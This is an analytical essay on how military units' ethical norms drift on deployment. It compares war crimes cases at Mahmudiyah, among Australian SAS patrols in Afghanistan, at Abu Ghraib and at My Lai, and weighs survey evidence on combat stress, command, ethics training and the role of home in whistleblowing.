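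The platoon held small checkpoints and outposts in one of the most dangerous parts of the country, often with only a few soldiers each. On 10 December 2005 an Iraqi man shot dead a squad leader and a team leader at a checkpoint. Twelve days later a bomb killed the platoon's lieutenant and another soldier. Several men then served as platoon sergeant in quick succession. Soldiers drank on duty and hit Iraqis during searches. After Private Steven Green spoke of wanting to kill Iraqis, an army mental health team saw him that December and sent him back to duty with medication.

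A commander can be harsh with soldiers and still be permissive in the sense of failing to inspect them. By Frederick's account, the visiting battalion commander told the platoon that its own mistakes had caused its soldiers' deaths. But some checkpoints still lacked an experienced sergeant, and the man in charge of the post on 12 March was one of the four who went to the house.

Bravo Company's other two platoons worked in the same area under the same captain and battalion commander and faced the same bombs, but no one in either platoon committed a crime like this one. Frederick attributes much of the difference to their platoon sergeants, who were strong leaders and stayed in their posts. Those platoons also lost fewer men, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of steady leaders from the effect of grief. It is evidence, though, that neither danger nor remote outposts were enough to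 cause the crime. Green's history also matters, because the Army had to waive its usual standards on past offences to enlist him.

The murders fit norm drift only loosely, because a few men planned them in an afternoon and hid them from their leaders. Everyday conduct in the platoon had drifted to include drinking and beatings, which made it easier for soldiers to leave a post armed and unnoticed. Green confessed to a sergeant the day after the murders, but the sergeant kept quiet, and the Army accepted that insurgents had killed the family. In June, after insurgents had killed three more soldiers of the platoon at another thinly manned post, the sergeant told Private Justin Watt, who had taken no part in the murders, and Watt reported them. Military courts sentenced three of the four men to between 90 and 110 years, with the possibility of parole. Green had already left the Army, so a civilian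 court tried him and sentenced him to life.

### What the Brereton inquiry found in Afghanistan

The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) is an official outside the chain of command with powers similar to those of a royal commission. In 2016 the head of the Army asked the office to look into rumours of war crimes by special forces in Afghanistan. It appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, to lead the inquiry, which interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents. IGADF's *Final Inquiry Report* (2020), commonly called the Brereton report, sets out credible information that Australian soldiers unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two others. It counts 25 perpetrators or accessories, a few of them involved more than once. The inquiry found no substance in 28 other incidents that it examined in detail.

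"Credible information" is a lower standard of proof than the balance of probabilities that civil courts use. Brereton compared it to reasonable grounds for a supposition, but he generally wanted eyewitnesses, corroboration or strong circumstantial evidence before making such a finding. None of the 23 incidents involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle, and most of the victims were already prisoners.

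Brereton placed most of the responsibility on a small number of patrol commanders, the corporals and sergeants who each led a small team. He concluded that the crimes began, continued and stayed hidden at their level. Some of them practised "blooding", in which a patrol commander ordered a junior soldier to shoot a prisoner for his first kill. The patrol then placed a weapon or radio beside the body and agreed on a cover story. According to the IGADF inquiry, junior soldiers obeyed partly because a patrol commander was a "demigod" who could end the career they had worked so hard for, and partly because they were far from the norms of ordinary Australian life.

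The planted objects, which soldiers called throwdowns, are one of the clearest examples of norm drift in these cases. Brereton thought the practice probably started as a way to avoid questions when a person whom soldiers had shot lawfully turned out to be unarmed. Whetham heard instead that it started because Australian forces often had to release detainees within days if they lacked evidence, so soldiers planted items to keep men they believed to be insurgents in detention. He found that soldiers were already using throwdowns in 2008, but on a smaller scale and more discreetly than in later years. On either account, the practice seemed to the soldiers who started it a practical fix for a bad rule, but soldiers later used throwdowns to conceal murders. By 2012 or 2013, troop commanders had come to suspect that soldiers were planting objects, but apparently did not suspect the murders.

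Troop commanders were badly placed to find out what their patrols did. A troop commander usually watched from a distance while patrols cleared a compound, and he was always on his first tour with the task group. The sergeants he nominally commanded had helped to select and train him. Whetham describes one troop commander who refused to let his soldiers shoot "spotters", people they suspected of reporting Australian movements to the enemy. His men thought him impossible to work with, and his superiors were seen as giving him no support. Investigators have no reports of incidents from that deployment. This suggests that the officer's limits worked, but the evidence is weak because the unit punished informers.

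Brereton found a consistent pattern of misconduct in at least two squadrons of the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), but no such pattern in the 2nd Commando Regiment, which served in the same task group. He attributed the difference to the commandos' officers, who stayed in practical command of operations. But he admitted that his team might have had less success in getting the commandos to talk.

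The patrols also created much of their own isolation. Headquarters had drones, lawyers and a system of inquiries, and local elders and the Red Cross complained repeatedly. Thom, Cornall and Black, whom the government appointed to oversee the response to Brereton's findings, describe several ways this oversight failed in their *Final Report to the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence* (2023). They note that surveillance aircraft typically moved away once soldiers were on the ground, and that patrols came to delay reporting shootings until they were back at base. Officers who made quick assessments of complaints tended to look for evidence against the complainant. Staff officers wrote up engagements in stock phrases that showed compliance with the rules. Some of them were trying to shield their soldiers from what they saw as petty scrutiny, and did not know what they were helping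 to hide.

### Going home between tours

Between 2005 and 2013 Australia kept special forces in the Middle East for more than 3,000 days, drawing on a small pool of people who deployed repeatedly, returning home in between. The incidents Brereton described date from 2009, 2010, 2012 and 2013. The killings recurred on later rotations and, by Whetham's reading, probably peaked in 2012 and 2013, which suggests that going home did not restore the units' standards.

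The Army's own reformers blamed the repeated tours. In 2018 the Army asked David Irvine, a former intelligence chief, to assess changes in Special Operations Command, the headquarters over both regiments. Irvine (2018) concluded that a "warrior culture" had formed through repeated tours involving close combat, and that the command's culture had begun to drift away from normal military standards. By 2014–15 the command was "ragged and run down". Irvine did not reinvestigate any alleged crime and took the command's own diagnosis as his starting point, so his review is good evidence of what its leaders had come to believe but weak evidence of what caused the killings.

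SAS soldiers went home to their regiment as well as their households, so their case does not show that home has no corrective effect. The IGADF inquiry found that the attitudes behind the crimes grew in the regiment's squadrons in Australia, where the same sergeants dominated and some commanders encouraged these attitudes. The task group in Afghanistan drew its people from several units for a few months at a time, so it had little chance to develop a culture of its own. Soldiers who left Afghanistan kept training with the group whose norms had drifted, and later deployed with it again.

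Families rarely knew enough to object, because special forces work was secret and soldiers believed that what happened outside the base should stay there. Short breaks between tours may have further weakened any influence families had. Thom and colleagues report that commanders readily waived the compulsory rest period, and that a rising number of waivers was an early sign of overuse from about 2008.

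Some soldiers do seem to have recovered their ordinary judgement. Brereton was sure that at least some of those who had taken part regretted it and were still struggling with what they had done. But remorse did not lead them to report the crimes, even after years of homecomings. The rumours reached the Army's leaders only after the main mission ended in 2014, when the commander of special operations hired a sociologist, Samantha Crompvoets, to study the command's culture and soldiers talked to her. She was an outsider with no stake in the group, and the commander wanted to hear what she found.

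The soldiers' conduct might have been worse had they stayed in Afghanistan for the whole period without breaks at home, but there is no way to check. The inquiry did not publish enough about individuals to show whether the same soldiers killed on successive tours or patrol commanders recruited new men each time. IGADF stressed that the vast majority of special forces soldiers deployed repeatedly without committing war crimes. The case therefore shows that returning home is not enough to reset the norms of a group that stays together, keeps its secrets and goes back under the same leaders. It is unclear from this case how much time at home helps a soldier who returns alone or talks freely.

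### Reforms, blame and prosecutions up to 2026

Reform began before Brereton reported. From 2015 the command tightened its oversight, created a joint training centre and brought its staff back under the Army's ordinary personnel system. Irvine judged in 2018 that any cultural decline appeared to have stopped, though junior soldiers still tended to confuse ethics with obeying the law. In January 2021 the head of the Army made it an offence to witness misconduct and fail to report it. By 2023 Thom and colleagues thought the risk of similar events was substantially lower.

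Nobody can say which change produced the improvement, because better rules, new personnel and a respite from constant combat came together. About 80 percent of special forces personnel had joined since 2015, and Irvine credited the respite with making the reset possible. The reforms have not yet been tested in another long war, the condition under which the old standards failed. Thom and colleagues warned that attention could fade as today's leaders move on.

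Thom and colleagues also disagreed with Brereton about blame. He held that responsibility did not extend to the headquarters above the task group. They replied that if nobody senior knew, that was itself an organisational failure, and pointed out that his terms of reference had not required the most senior leaders to give evidence. Their argument is the stronger account of causes, because senior officers decided how often the same small force would deploy and how closely anyone would supervise it. Those decisions matter whether or not they carry criminal guilt. In 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, stripped several former commanders of medals for their service.

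Criminal cases have moved slowly. The government created an Office of the Special Investigator, which works with the federal police. In February 2026 its director-general, Moraitis, told senators that it had begun 53 investigations, of which 13 were still active, and that one former soldier faced a charge (*Opening statement*, 2026). Police charged the soldier, Oliver Schulz, with murder in 2023 after the broadcaster ABC showed helmet-camera footage of him shooting an Afghan man in a field in 2012 (Rubinsztein-Dunlop, *Former SAS trooper to be first Australian soldier to face war crime*, 2025). Schulz pleaded not guilty in October 2025. A prosecutor said his trial could not start before 2027 because security restrictions had kept lawyers on both sides from seeing much of the evidence (*Australian Accused of Afghanistan War Crime Pleads Not Guilty But Trial Held*, 2025).

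On 7 April 2026 police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier. The federal prosecution service (CDPP) lists five counts of murder as a war crime in *Attorney-General (Cth) v Benjamin Roberts-Smith* (2026), over five deaths between April 2009 and October 2012. Most of the counts allege that he helped or procured a killing by someone else. He denies them all. The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026) reported that he told a radio interviewer in October that he had murdered nobody. Fourteen years after the last alleged killing, no jury has yet tested the evidence in any of the Australian cases.

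### Comparing the cases

The table sets the three units beside Abu Ghraib. Each cell describes the group that committed the crimes, not the whole force.

| Case | Unit climate | Command permissiveness | Isolation | How the conduct came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib, 2003 | Guards accepted abuse as routine on the night shift | Weak supervision; confusing rules from above | Partial: inspectors came but could not compel change | A soldier gave photographs to investigators |
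| Canadian Airborne Regiment, Somalia, 1993 | Poor before deployment, worst in 2 Commando | High: officers loosened shooting rules and allowed abuse | Moderate: a remote camp, but only three months into the tour | A reporter visiting the camp broke the story |
| 1st Platoon, Mahmudiyah, 2006 | Declined after the deaths of leaders | Little approval, but poor supervision of small posts | High: a few soldiers alone at each checkpoint | A private in the platoon reported it three months later |
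| Australian SAS patrols, Afghanistan, 2009–13 | Worsened over repeated tours; grew in home squadrons | High among patrol commanders; officers accepted lesser breaches | High, and largely of the patrols' own making | Rumours reached a sociologist; helmet-camera footage later emerged |

No single condition is equally strong in every row. Isolation was weakest in Somalia and Iraq's main prison, and officers openly approved of abuse mainly in Somalia. Poor supervision of the people doing the work comes closest to being a common factor. That finding deserves some suspicion, though, because investigators know that something went wrong and look for the person who should have prevented it, so nearly every inquiry into a disaster finds poor supervision.

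Inquiries are also a poor guide to risk because they begin only after a crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one platoon in 1,000 commits a serious crime and that every such platoon had weak leaders and exposed posts. If a quarter of all platoons have these conditions, 0.4 percent of the platoons in them will commit such a crime. If one in twenty has them, the figure is 2 percent. The inquiries would have the same findings in both cases, because nobody counted the platoons that had these conditions but committed no serious crime.

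Comparisons with neighbouring units reduce this problem but do not remove it. Bravo Company's other platoons and the 2nd Commando Regiment worked under similar strain, and steadier leadership is the most plausible reason for the difference in each pair. But there are only two pairs, and writers chose them because one unit in each was already notorious. Investigators also examined the notorious units more thoroughly.

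The last column of the table shows that these crimes came to light through a visiting reporter, a few troubled soldiers, a sociologist and a camera. A unit with no visitors and no doubters might keep its crimes secret indefinitely, so the known cases may also be biased toward the least isolated units.

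## Surveys of soldiers: time deployed, commanders and ethics training

Surveys cover soldiers whom inquiries miss, because researchers ask many people the same questions, most of whom never abused anyone. But researchers have to rely on what soldiers will admit, and tend to ask about less serious acts than the killings and torture that inquiries investigate.

### What American soldiers in Iraq admitted

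During the Iraq war, the US Army sent a Mental Health Advisory Team each year to survey soldiers' morale and stress. In 2006 the commanding general asked the team to add questions about battlefield ethics. That year's survey, MHAT IV, covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). In the autumn of 2007 the team put the same questions to 2,195 soldiers (U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General, 2008, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V*). *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the soldiers' answers from both years.

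| Soldiers' answers | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property when it was not necessary | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 6% | 6% |
| Members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
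| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

Most soldiers did not admit to hitting anyone or breaking anything, but fewer than half said they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. In 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used the 2006 results to argue that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers.

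The attitude figures make soldiers' views look a little worse than they are. Soldiers answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so those who did not say they would report a killing include some who were unsure. The conduct figures probably understate misconduct. *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* cautions that some soldiers may not be comfortable admitting to acts such as killing a non-combatant, even in a survey.

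The phrase "when it was not necessary" is a more serious problem for studying norm drift. Warner and colleagues explain that the Army chose somewhat subjective wording to encourage honest answers, but this leaves each soldier to decide what was necessary. Soldiers in a unit whose norms have drifted may sincerely believe they had to kick in a door or hit a prisoner, and so they would report less misconduct than soldiers in a stricter unit who did the same things.

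The samples were not random either. Local medical staff and officers chose the companies and soldiers, mainly from combat units, which face the most danger. The Army also announced that about 10 percent of troops had needlessly damaged property or hit someone, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 13 percent of soldiers for property damage alone. The results are therefore better for comparing groups of soldiers than for estimating how common abuse was in the whole force.

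### Combat, anger and mental illness

In 2006, soldiers who reported a lot of anger, heavy combat or symptoms of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as other soldiers. In the 2007 survey, among junior soldiers who spent the same number of hours outside their base, about 19 percent of those with symptoms of depression, anxiety or acute stress had needlessly damaged property, compared with 10 percent of the others.

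Combat could explain the link between mental illness and abuse by causing both. Warner and colleagues tested this by surveying 421 soldiers from one brigade. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having hit a non-combatant or needlessly damaged property. That difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for combat, depression and the soldiers' backgrounds. Each additional combat experience raised the odds by about 7 percent, so ten would roughly double them. But only 28 soldiers admitted to this kind of mistreatment, too few to rule out a modest effect of mental illness. Soldiers with symptoms of depression still had nearly three times the odds after the same adjustments, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

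Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, also found that PTSD was only weakly linked to unethical conduct. On a scale where zero means no link, the figures were 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD. The link with witnessing atrocities could arise because soldiers learn from their comrades what the unit tolerates, or because some units are more violent and their members both see and do more.

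### Whether time itself wears down restraint

In *Violence Against Civilians in the Second Intifada* (2013), the political scientist Devorah Manekin studied Israeli combat soldiers who served in the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005. She found that opportunistic violence was strongly associated with how long a soldier had been deployed among civilians. She concluded that long deployments erode social and moral norms, which makes soldiers more likely to act on their own impulses.

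For *The psychological toll of the intifada* (2008), Bleich, Gelkopf and colleagues telephoned 226 Israeli veterans who had served in close contact with Palestinian civilians. About a third had been perpetrators in violent incidents involving civilians, though some of that violence may have been authorized. Seventeen percent thought their own behavior had degraded civilians.

More time among civilians also means more opportunities to hurt them, so the association could appear even if norms never eroded. If each soldier in a badly led unit had a constant 4 percent chance of assaulting a civilian each month, about 12 percent would have done so after three months and about 39 percent after a year. In a well-led unit with a constant 1 percent monthly chance, the share would grow from 3 to 11 percent. A researcher who asked whether these soldiers had ever assaulted a civilian would find that violence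 increased with time, and increased faster under weak command, although nobody's restraint had changed. To establish erosion, researchers need to show that the monthly rate itself rises.

The 2007 survey in Iraq included soldiers at every stage of a 15-month tour. Reports of misconduct rose until about the ninth or tenth month and then fell. When the Army's researchers took combat experiences into account, time deployed was no longer linked to the rise. For insults and cursing, any one of nine experiences was enough to explain the link. These experiences included ambushes, handling human remains, seeing dead or seriously injured Americans, and facing a threat when the rules of engagement prevented a response. On this evidence, soldiers' conduct worsened because of what happened to them, and longer tours mattered mainly because more happened during them.

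The researchers found that combat could not account for the later fall. They saw a similar late improvement in mental health, and suspected that soldiers were cheered by the prospect of going home. However, the survey asked whether soldiers had done these things at any time in the deployment, so a soldier who could truthfully answer yes in one month could not truthfully answer no in a later one. Each soldier also answered only once, so the soldiers in their fourteenth month were different people from those in their ninth, often in different units with different experiences. Company membership accounted for 45 percent of the variation in combat experience. The late fall may therefore reflect differences between units, and so may the earlier rise.

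Two other comparisons count against the idea that time on deployment is enough to erode soldiers' ethics. Army tours were about twice as long as Marine tours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, yet Marines were less likely to agree that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. The Marines may have differed in training or in the fighting they saw, and this comparison covers attitudes rather than conduct. In 2007, soldiers on repeat deployments reported no more misconduct than soldiers on their first, although they had more mental health problems. Only 129 soldiers in the sample were on a third or fourth deployment, and most were sergeants, whose rank and experience may have hidden some erosion.

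Time did affect other things that could plausibly weaken restraint. Soldiers' alcohol use and stress-related problems at work increased over the months, even after the researchers accounted for combat. Morale was lowest between the eighth and tenth months. *Combat Misconduct Stress Behaviors*, a chapter of a 1994 US Army manual, lists drug and alcohol abuse among the signs of poor morale in a unit and warns that misconduct is most likely where morale is poor. Soldiers in Iraq also averaged only 5.6 hours of sleep a day. According to *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on military training exercises, researchers have linked lost sleep to a weaker ability to notice that a decision raises a moral issue.

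There is less evidence that boredom leads to misconduct. About 44 percent of junior soldiers in 2007 said that boring, repetitive work troubled them a lot, and these soldiers were more likely to have mental health problems even after the researchers accounted for combat. But the researchers did not connect boredom to misconduct. The evidence for losses is better, because seeing dead or badly injured Americans was one of the nine experiences that explained the rise in insults. The Mahmudiyah platoon, which lost several leaders in two weeks, fits this pattern, but so would any unit in a dangerous area.

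Overall, the surveys suggest that combat, rather than time deployed, was the main explanation in Iraq. They provide less evidence about soldiers who spend months guarding checkpoints or searching houses, and who may have daily power over civilians without much fighting. Manekin measured time among civilians, which is closer to that situation, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

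### What commanders can change

Manekin's most useful finding for armies is that long deployments were more likely to lead to opportunistic violence in units with weak command structures. She concluded that good command and discipline can prevent much of the harm. Her finding agrees with the comparison between platoons at Mahmudiyah, and it draws on soldiers whom no inquiry had singled out. As the constant-rate example shows, it does not prove that commanders stop norms from eroding, but a commander who keeps the monthly rate of assaults low is valuable whether or not norms erode.

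Manekin's dissertation, *The Production and Restraint of Counterinsurgent Violence in the Second Intifada* (2012), combined interviews, a survey and observation, and led to a book in 2020. Manekin defines command to include rules, enforcement and the values that soldiers absorb from training and leaders. Where this control was weak, soldiers committed more violence their leaders had not authorized, and were also less willing to take part in the violence their leaders wanted.

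Manekin describes a separate pattern, which she calls entrepreneurial violence, where commanders' wishes are unclear. Soldiers invent violent practices to solve problems in their work, and the practices spread. In *Why do some Israeli soldiers use unauthorized force?* (2016), she gives the example of an Israeli officer tried in 2009 for violence against detainees, whose unit's leaders testified that such violence was sometimes necessary. The pattern is close to what Whetham heard about the planted weapons in Afghanistan, which began as a way around a rule that soldiers found impractical. Entrepreneurial violence is probably the kind that best fits norm drift, because soldiers can adopt each new practice for a practical reason without deciding to abandon the old standard.

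The American surveys also found a link with stress. In 2007, soldiers who thought well of their unit's leaders, readiness and cohesion had less acute stress at every level of combat, and their stress rose less steeply as combat increased. But while morale and ratings of unit climate both improved between 2006 and 2007, the share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for killing an innocent person fell from 45.5 to 41.2 percent, adjusted for rank, sex and time deployed. This did not surprise the Army's researchers, because reporting a comrade goes against the bonds that soldiers form on deployment. An army that relied on morale to detect drift could therefore miss it. Soldiers may also need comrades who will support them when they object, a theme of Manekin's later *The limits of socialization and the underproduction of military violence*.

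Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, blamed senior civilian leaders, including Rumsfeld, for the 2006 results, in which more than a third of the troops surveyed said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life. It said the leaders' statements had confused soldiers about the treatment of prisoners. The survey can't show whether this is right, because all the soldiers in it served under the same civilian leaders, leaving no other group to compare them with.

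### Whether a short ethics course helped

The 2007 results prompted the general in charge of one American division in Iraq to order ethics training for all his soldiers. The division's psychiatrist led a team that included a lawyer, a doctor and a chaplain, and they designed a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training reached everyone. Each session used clips from films such as *Platoon* to start a discussion about searching villages, looting, killing civilians and reporting comrades. Leaders worked from a script but could connect it to problems their unit was facing.

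Warner and colleagues evaluated the training in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They had answers from 397 of its soldiers, who took the 2007 survey three to four months into a 15-month tour. The brigade held the training in the seventh and eighth months. About three months later, the researchers invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to complete a new anonymous survey, and 421 agreed. Both groups reported on their own conduct over about three months.

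| Soldiers' answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

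Willingness to report comrades rose by more than 20 percentage points on nearly every question. Across the whole force, it had barely changed between 2006 and 2007. The evidence on conduct is more mixed. Property damage fell sharply, but the fall in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, could easily be due to chance. Reports that units modified or ignored the rules of engagement did not clearly change.

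The study had no comparison brigade that went without the training, so nobody knows how conduct would have changed without it. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers also couldn't follow individual soldiers. They mainly argue that misconduct elsewhere in Iraq increased with time deployed, so they would have expected the brigade's conduct to get worse. That is reasonable, but the 2007 survey had found misconduct falling after about the ninth month, and the second group answered in roughly the tenth to twelfth. The late fall elsewhere started from a high level, though, so it probably does not explain why misconduct in this brigade ended up below its own starting point.

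A more troubling alternative explanation is that the fighting eased. In the first group, 50 percent of soldiers had been attacked or ambushed at some point in the deployment, compared with 51 percent in the second group, which had been in Iraq about seven months longer. Perhaps the same half of the brigade did nearly all the fighting throughout. But if the later months were calmer, soldiers had less provocation in the period they were describing, and their conduct might have improved without any training.

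The training also taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. Warner and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter because the surveys were anonymous and the second came months after the sessions. It could still have affected answers to the questions about reporting, which asked what soldiers would do rather than what they had done. Even so, a change in what soldiers say their unit expects is a change in unit climate. The researchers credited the discussions with leaders more than the film clips, but they did not test the two separately.

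### Surveys since 2020

Some newer surveys ask about moral injury, lasting distress after a person does, sees or fails to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025) found that 26 percent of the Swedish veterans surveyed had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment. Of these 504 people, eight had symptoms severe enough to count as moral injury. Their accounts include commanders who refused to send help to a police post under attack, and foreign soldiers who took children to their rooms. *Moral Injury and COVID‐Related Stress Among Post‐9/11 Veterans* cites a 2013 American survey in which about a quarter of 564 combat veterans reported morally injurious wrongdoing by others.

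These figures can't show how many soldiers did wrong, because a veteran can feel moral injury over something he only watched. They also don't show whether conduct changed during a tour. Their advantage is that the veterans had left the war and could judge it from a distance, whereas the soldiers in the Iraq surveys were still living with the comrades they were asked to report.

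## Whether contact with home and return from deployment correct soldiers

Distance from a war may help veterans to judge it, but this does not show that going home makes soldiers more restrained. A soldier can regret what his unit did and still say nothing, or return to the same comrades and the same habits, as the Australian rotations suggest. "Home" is also too loose a word to test, because it could help in at least four ways:

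- A competing standard: people at home expect conduct that the unit no longer expects.
- Someone to tell: a soldier can describe what happened to a person outside the unit.
- A break from the unit: a soldier spends time away from comrades, danger and fatigue.
- Consequences: courts, legislators, journalists or neighbours can make wrongdoing costly.

A soldier on leave gets a break but might tell nobody what the unit has been doing. A soldier's letter to a legislator can bring consequences even if going home did not change the writer's standards. Engineers might find substitutes for rest, outside reporting or the correction of standards in an AI system, which has no home, but they would need to know which of these matter.

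### The hold of the small group

Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, asked why German soldiers fought on so stubbornly when they were losing. They concluded that the main reason was the soldier's "primary group", the handful of men he lived with, who gave him comradeship, esteem and protection, and that Nazi convictions mattered very little. Family ties competed with loyalty to this group. Prisoners recalled that discussion of surrender often began when men talked about their families, and the German authorities told families to keep their hardships out of letters to the front.

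If Shils and Janowitz were right, home has the least influence over soldiers in close-knit units, where abuse is also easiest to hide. But they studied why men fight and surrender, not how they treat civilians, and other researchers gave ideology a larger role. Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016) describes Peter Weidenreich's wartime study of German prisoners, which listed faith in Hitler among soldiers' reasons for fighting, along with comradeship, fear and good leadership. The historian Omer Bartov later argued that casualties on the eastern front destroyed most primary groups, but the army kept fighting and committing enormous crimes. He gave more weight to Nazi indoctrination, much of which young soldiers had absorbed before they enlisted, so in his view home was one of the places where they had learned the wrong standard.

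In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), Janowitz argued that a democracy's military should stay integrated with the society it serves. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued three years earlier that civilians could best control a professional military that kept to its own sphere. Their debate was mainly about politics, but Janowitz's idea suggests that soldiers with strong civilian ties should be harder to draw into abuse.

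Two armies that came fairly close to his ideal did not avoid it. Before the United States ended the draft in 1973, its wartime armies consisted largely of civilians temporarily in uniform, who brought many of their moral values with them, according to *Not Just Following Orders* (Levesque, 2014), a history of soldiers who reported atrocities in Vietnam. Yet the brigade responsible for My Lai committed the massacre only about three months after leaving Hawaii on 5 December 1967. Israel's army has long had an even closer relationship with its society. Levy's *Military–Society Relations* quotes an Israeli general of the 1950s who called the civilian "a soldier on eleven months' annual leave".

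Levy also describes the decline of this ideal, but Israeli soldiers in the second Palestinian uprising still served within a few hours' drive of their families. Manekin nevertheless found opportunistic violence among them. Palestinian bombers were attacking Israeli cities at the time, so some families may have shared a soldier's anger. Nobody knows whether the soldiers would have behaved worse with weaker ties to home, but close ties did not prevent abuse.

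### Values that soldiers bring with them

Some soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot. Levesque discusses the theologian Rives Duncan's 1997 argument that military training had taught these men obedience but given them little moral or religious guidance, so when they received an obviously immoral order, they fell back on what they had learned before they enlisted. In his view, those with strong religious faith or years of Sunday school could recognise the order as wrong without much reflection. This is plausible, but many of the men who did shoot had probably gone to Sunday school too, since a great many American children did in the 1950s.

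In her 2017 article on Israeli soldiers, *The limits of socialization and the underproduction of military violence*, Manekin found that the ambiguities of deployment could undermine norms that soldiers had learned in training. Resistance to violence could emerge, grow and become more open when soldiers held competing norms and had social support for their dissent. The competing norms can come from home, and the support might come from family, friends or comrades. Some of the support may result from the resistance, since soldiers who already object to violence are likely to seek out people who agree with them.

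Refusing to take part in an atrocity does not stop others from committing it. Levesque found that most soldiers in Vietnam did not commit atrocities, and that witnesses far outnumbered perpetrators, but only a small fraction of the witnesses reported what they saw. One who did, known by the pseudonym Sven Erikkson, refused to join his patrol in raping and murdering a young woman. He told a captain, who promised to investigate but did not. Erikkson then told a chaplain, who contacted the Army's criminal investigators, and courts-martial followed. Erikkson's standards kept him from taking part, but getting the crime prosecuted also required a listener who was willing to act.

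### How Ridenhour and Darby came to report

Ron Ridenhour did not witness the My Lai massacre and never served in Charlie Company, which committed it. According to his letter (Ridenhour, 1969), he first heard of the killings in late April 1968 from a soldier he had known in Hawaii. He was sceptical, so over the next seven months he questioned four more men from the company. He then went home to Arizona, left the Army, and wrote the letter to the government on 29 March 1969.

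The letter helps explain why soldiers still in the company kept quiet. Michael Bernhardt, who had refused to shoot, told Ridenhour that the company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had warned him that evening not to do anything stupid like write to his congressman. Bernhardt had nine months left in Vietnam and thought fighting the enemy was dangerous enough without added danger from his own side.

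The Army already had a report from one of its own pilots, Hugh Thompson, who had seen the massacre from his helicopter and told his commander about it when he returned to base. According to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*, the officer in charge of the operation dismissed the complaint, and a further inquiry produced a two-page memo that blamed artillery and helicopter gunships for about 20 deaths. Ridenhour sent his letter to the president, 23 members of Congress and several senior officials, according to American Heritage. General William Westmoreland forwarded a copy to Army inspectors and ordered them to investigate, and that September the Army charged Lieutenant William Calley with 109 murders.

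Being home protected Ridenhour from reprisals in Vietnam and helped him reach people outside the local commanders' control. It probably did little to change his standards, because the stories had already horrified him in Vietnam, where he gathered his evidence. In Arizona, his family and close friends suggested that he drop the matter, while a former high-school teacher, Arthur Oman, encouraged him to write.

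Levesque found that soldiers who trusted the Army usually reported atrocities to their own commanders, while those who had lost that trust turned to Congress, journalists or the antiwar movement. Some came forward only after the journalist Seymour Hersh exposed My Lai in November 1969, so public attention at home could prompt soldiers to report what they had kept to themselves. It also attracted a few men who used the issue for their own ends, such as lenient treatment at a court-martial.

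Joseph Darby reported the abuse at Abu Ghraib while he was still living beside the guards who had committed it. He worked in an office at the prison, not on the cell block. In CBS News' *Exposing The Truth Of Abu Ghraib* (2006), he said he had asked Charles Graner for scenic photographs to send home, and Graner had handed him two discs. Darby laughed at a picture of a pyramid of naked men because he thought they were American soldiers fooling around. The next picture showed Graner and another guard standing behind the men, and Darby realised they were prisoners.

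Darby's mother told Deseret News that he phoned her from Iraq sometime before Christmas 2003. He said he had not slept or eaten, and asked what she would do if she knew something. She told him she would remain true to herself. He went to the investigators on 13 January. She did not know what was troubling him, so it is hard to say whether the call changed his mind or confirmed a decision he had already made.

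Both men were close enough to the offenders to hear about the crimes but had not taken part, so they had less to fear from an investigation. Soldiers in that position may be better placed to report than guilty comrades who have gone home, who could go to prison if they confessed.

### When people at home side with the accused

Darby tried to report anonymously, but an investigator worked out within 45 minutes that the discs had come from him. The guards under suspicion kept their weapons and stayed on the base for almost a month, and Darby slept with a pistol under his pillow. Rumsfeld later named him on television. Darby said his comrades in Iraq gave him more support than he had expected.

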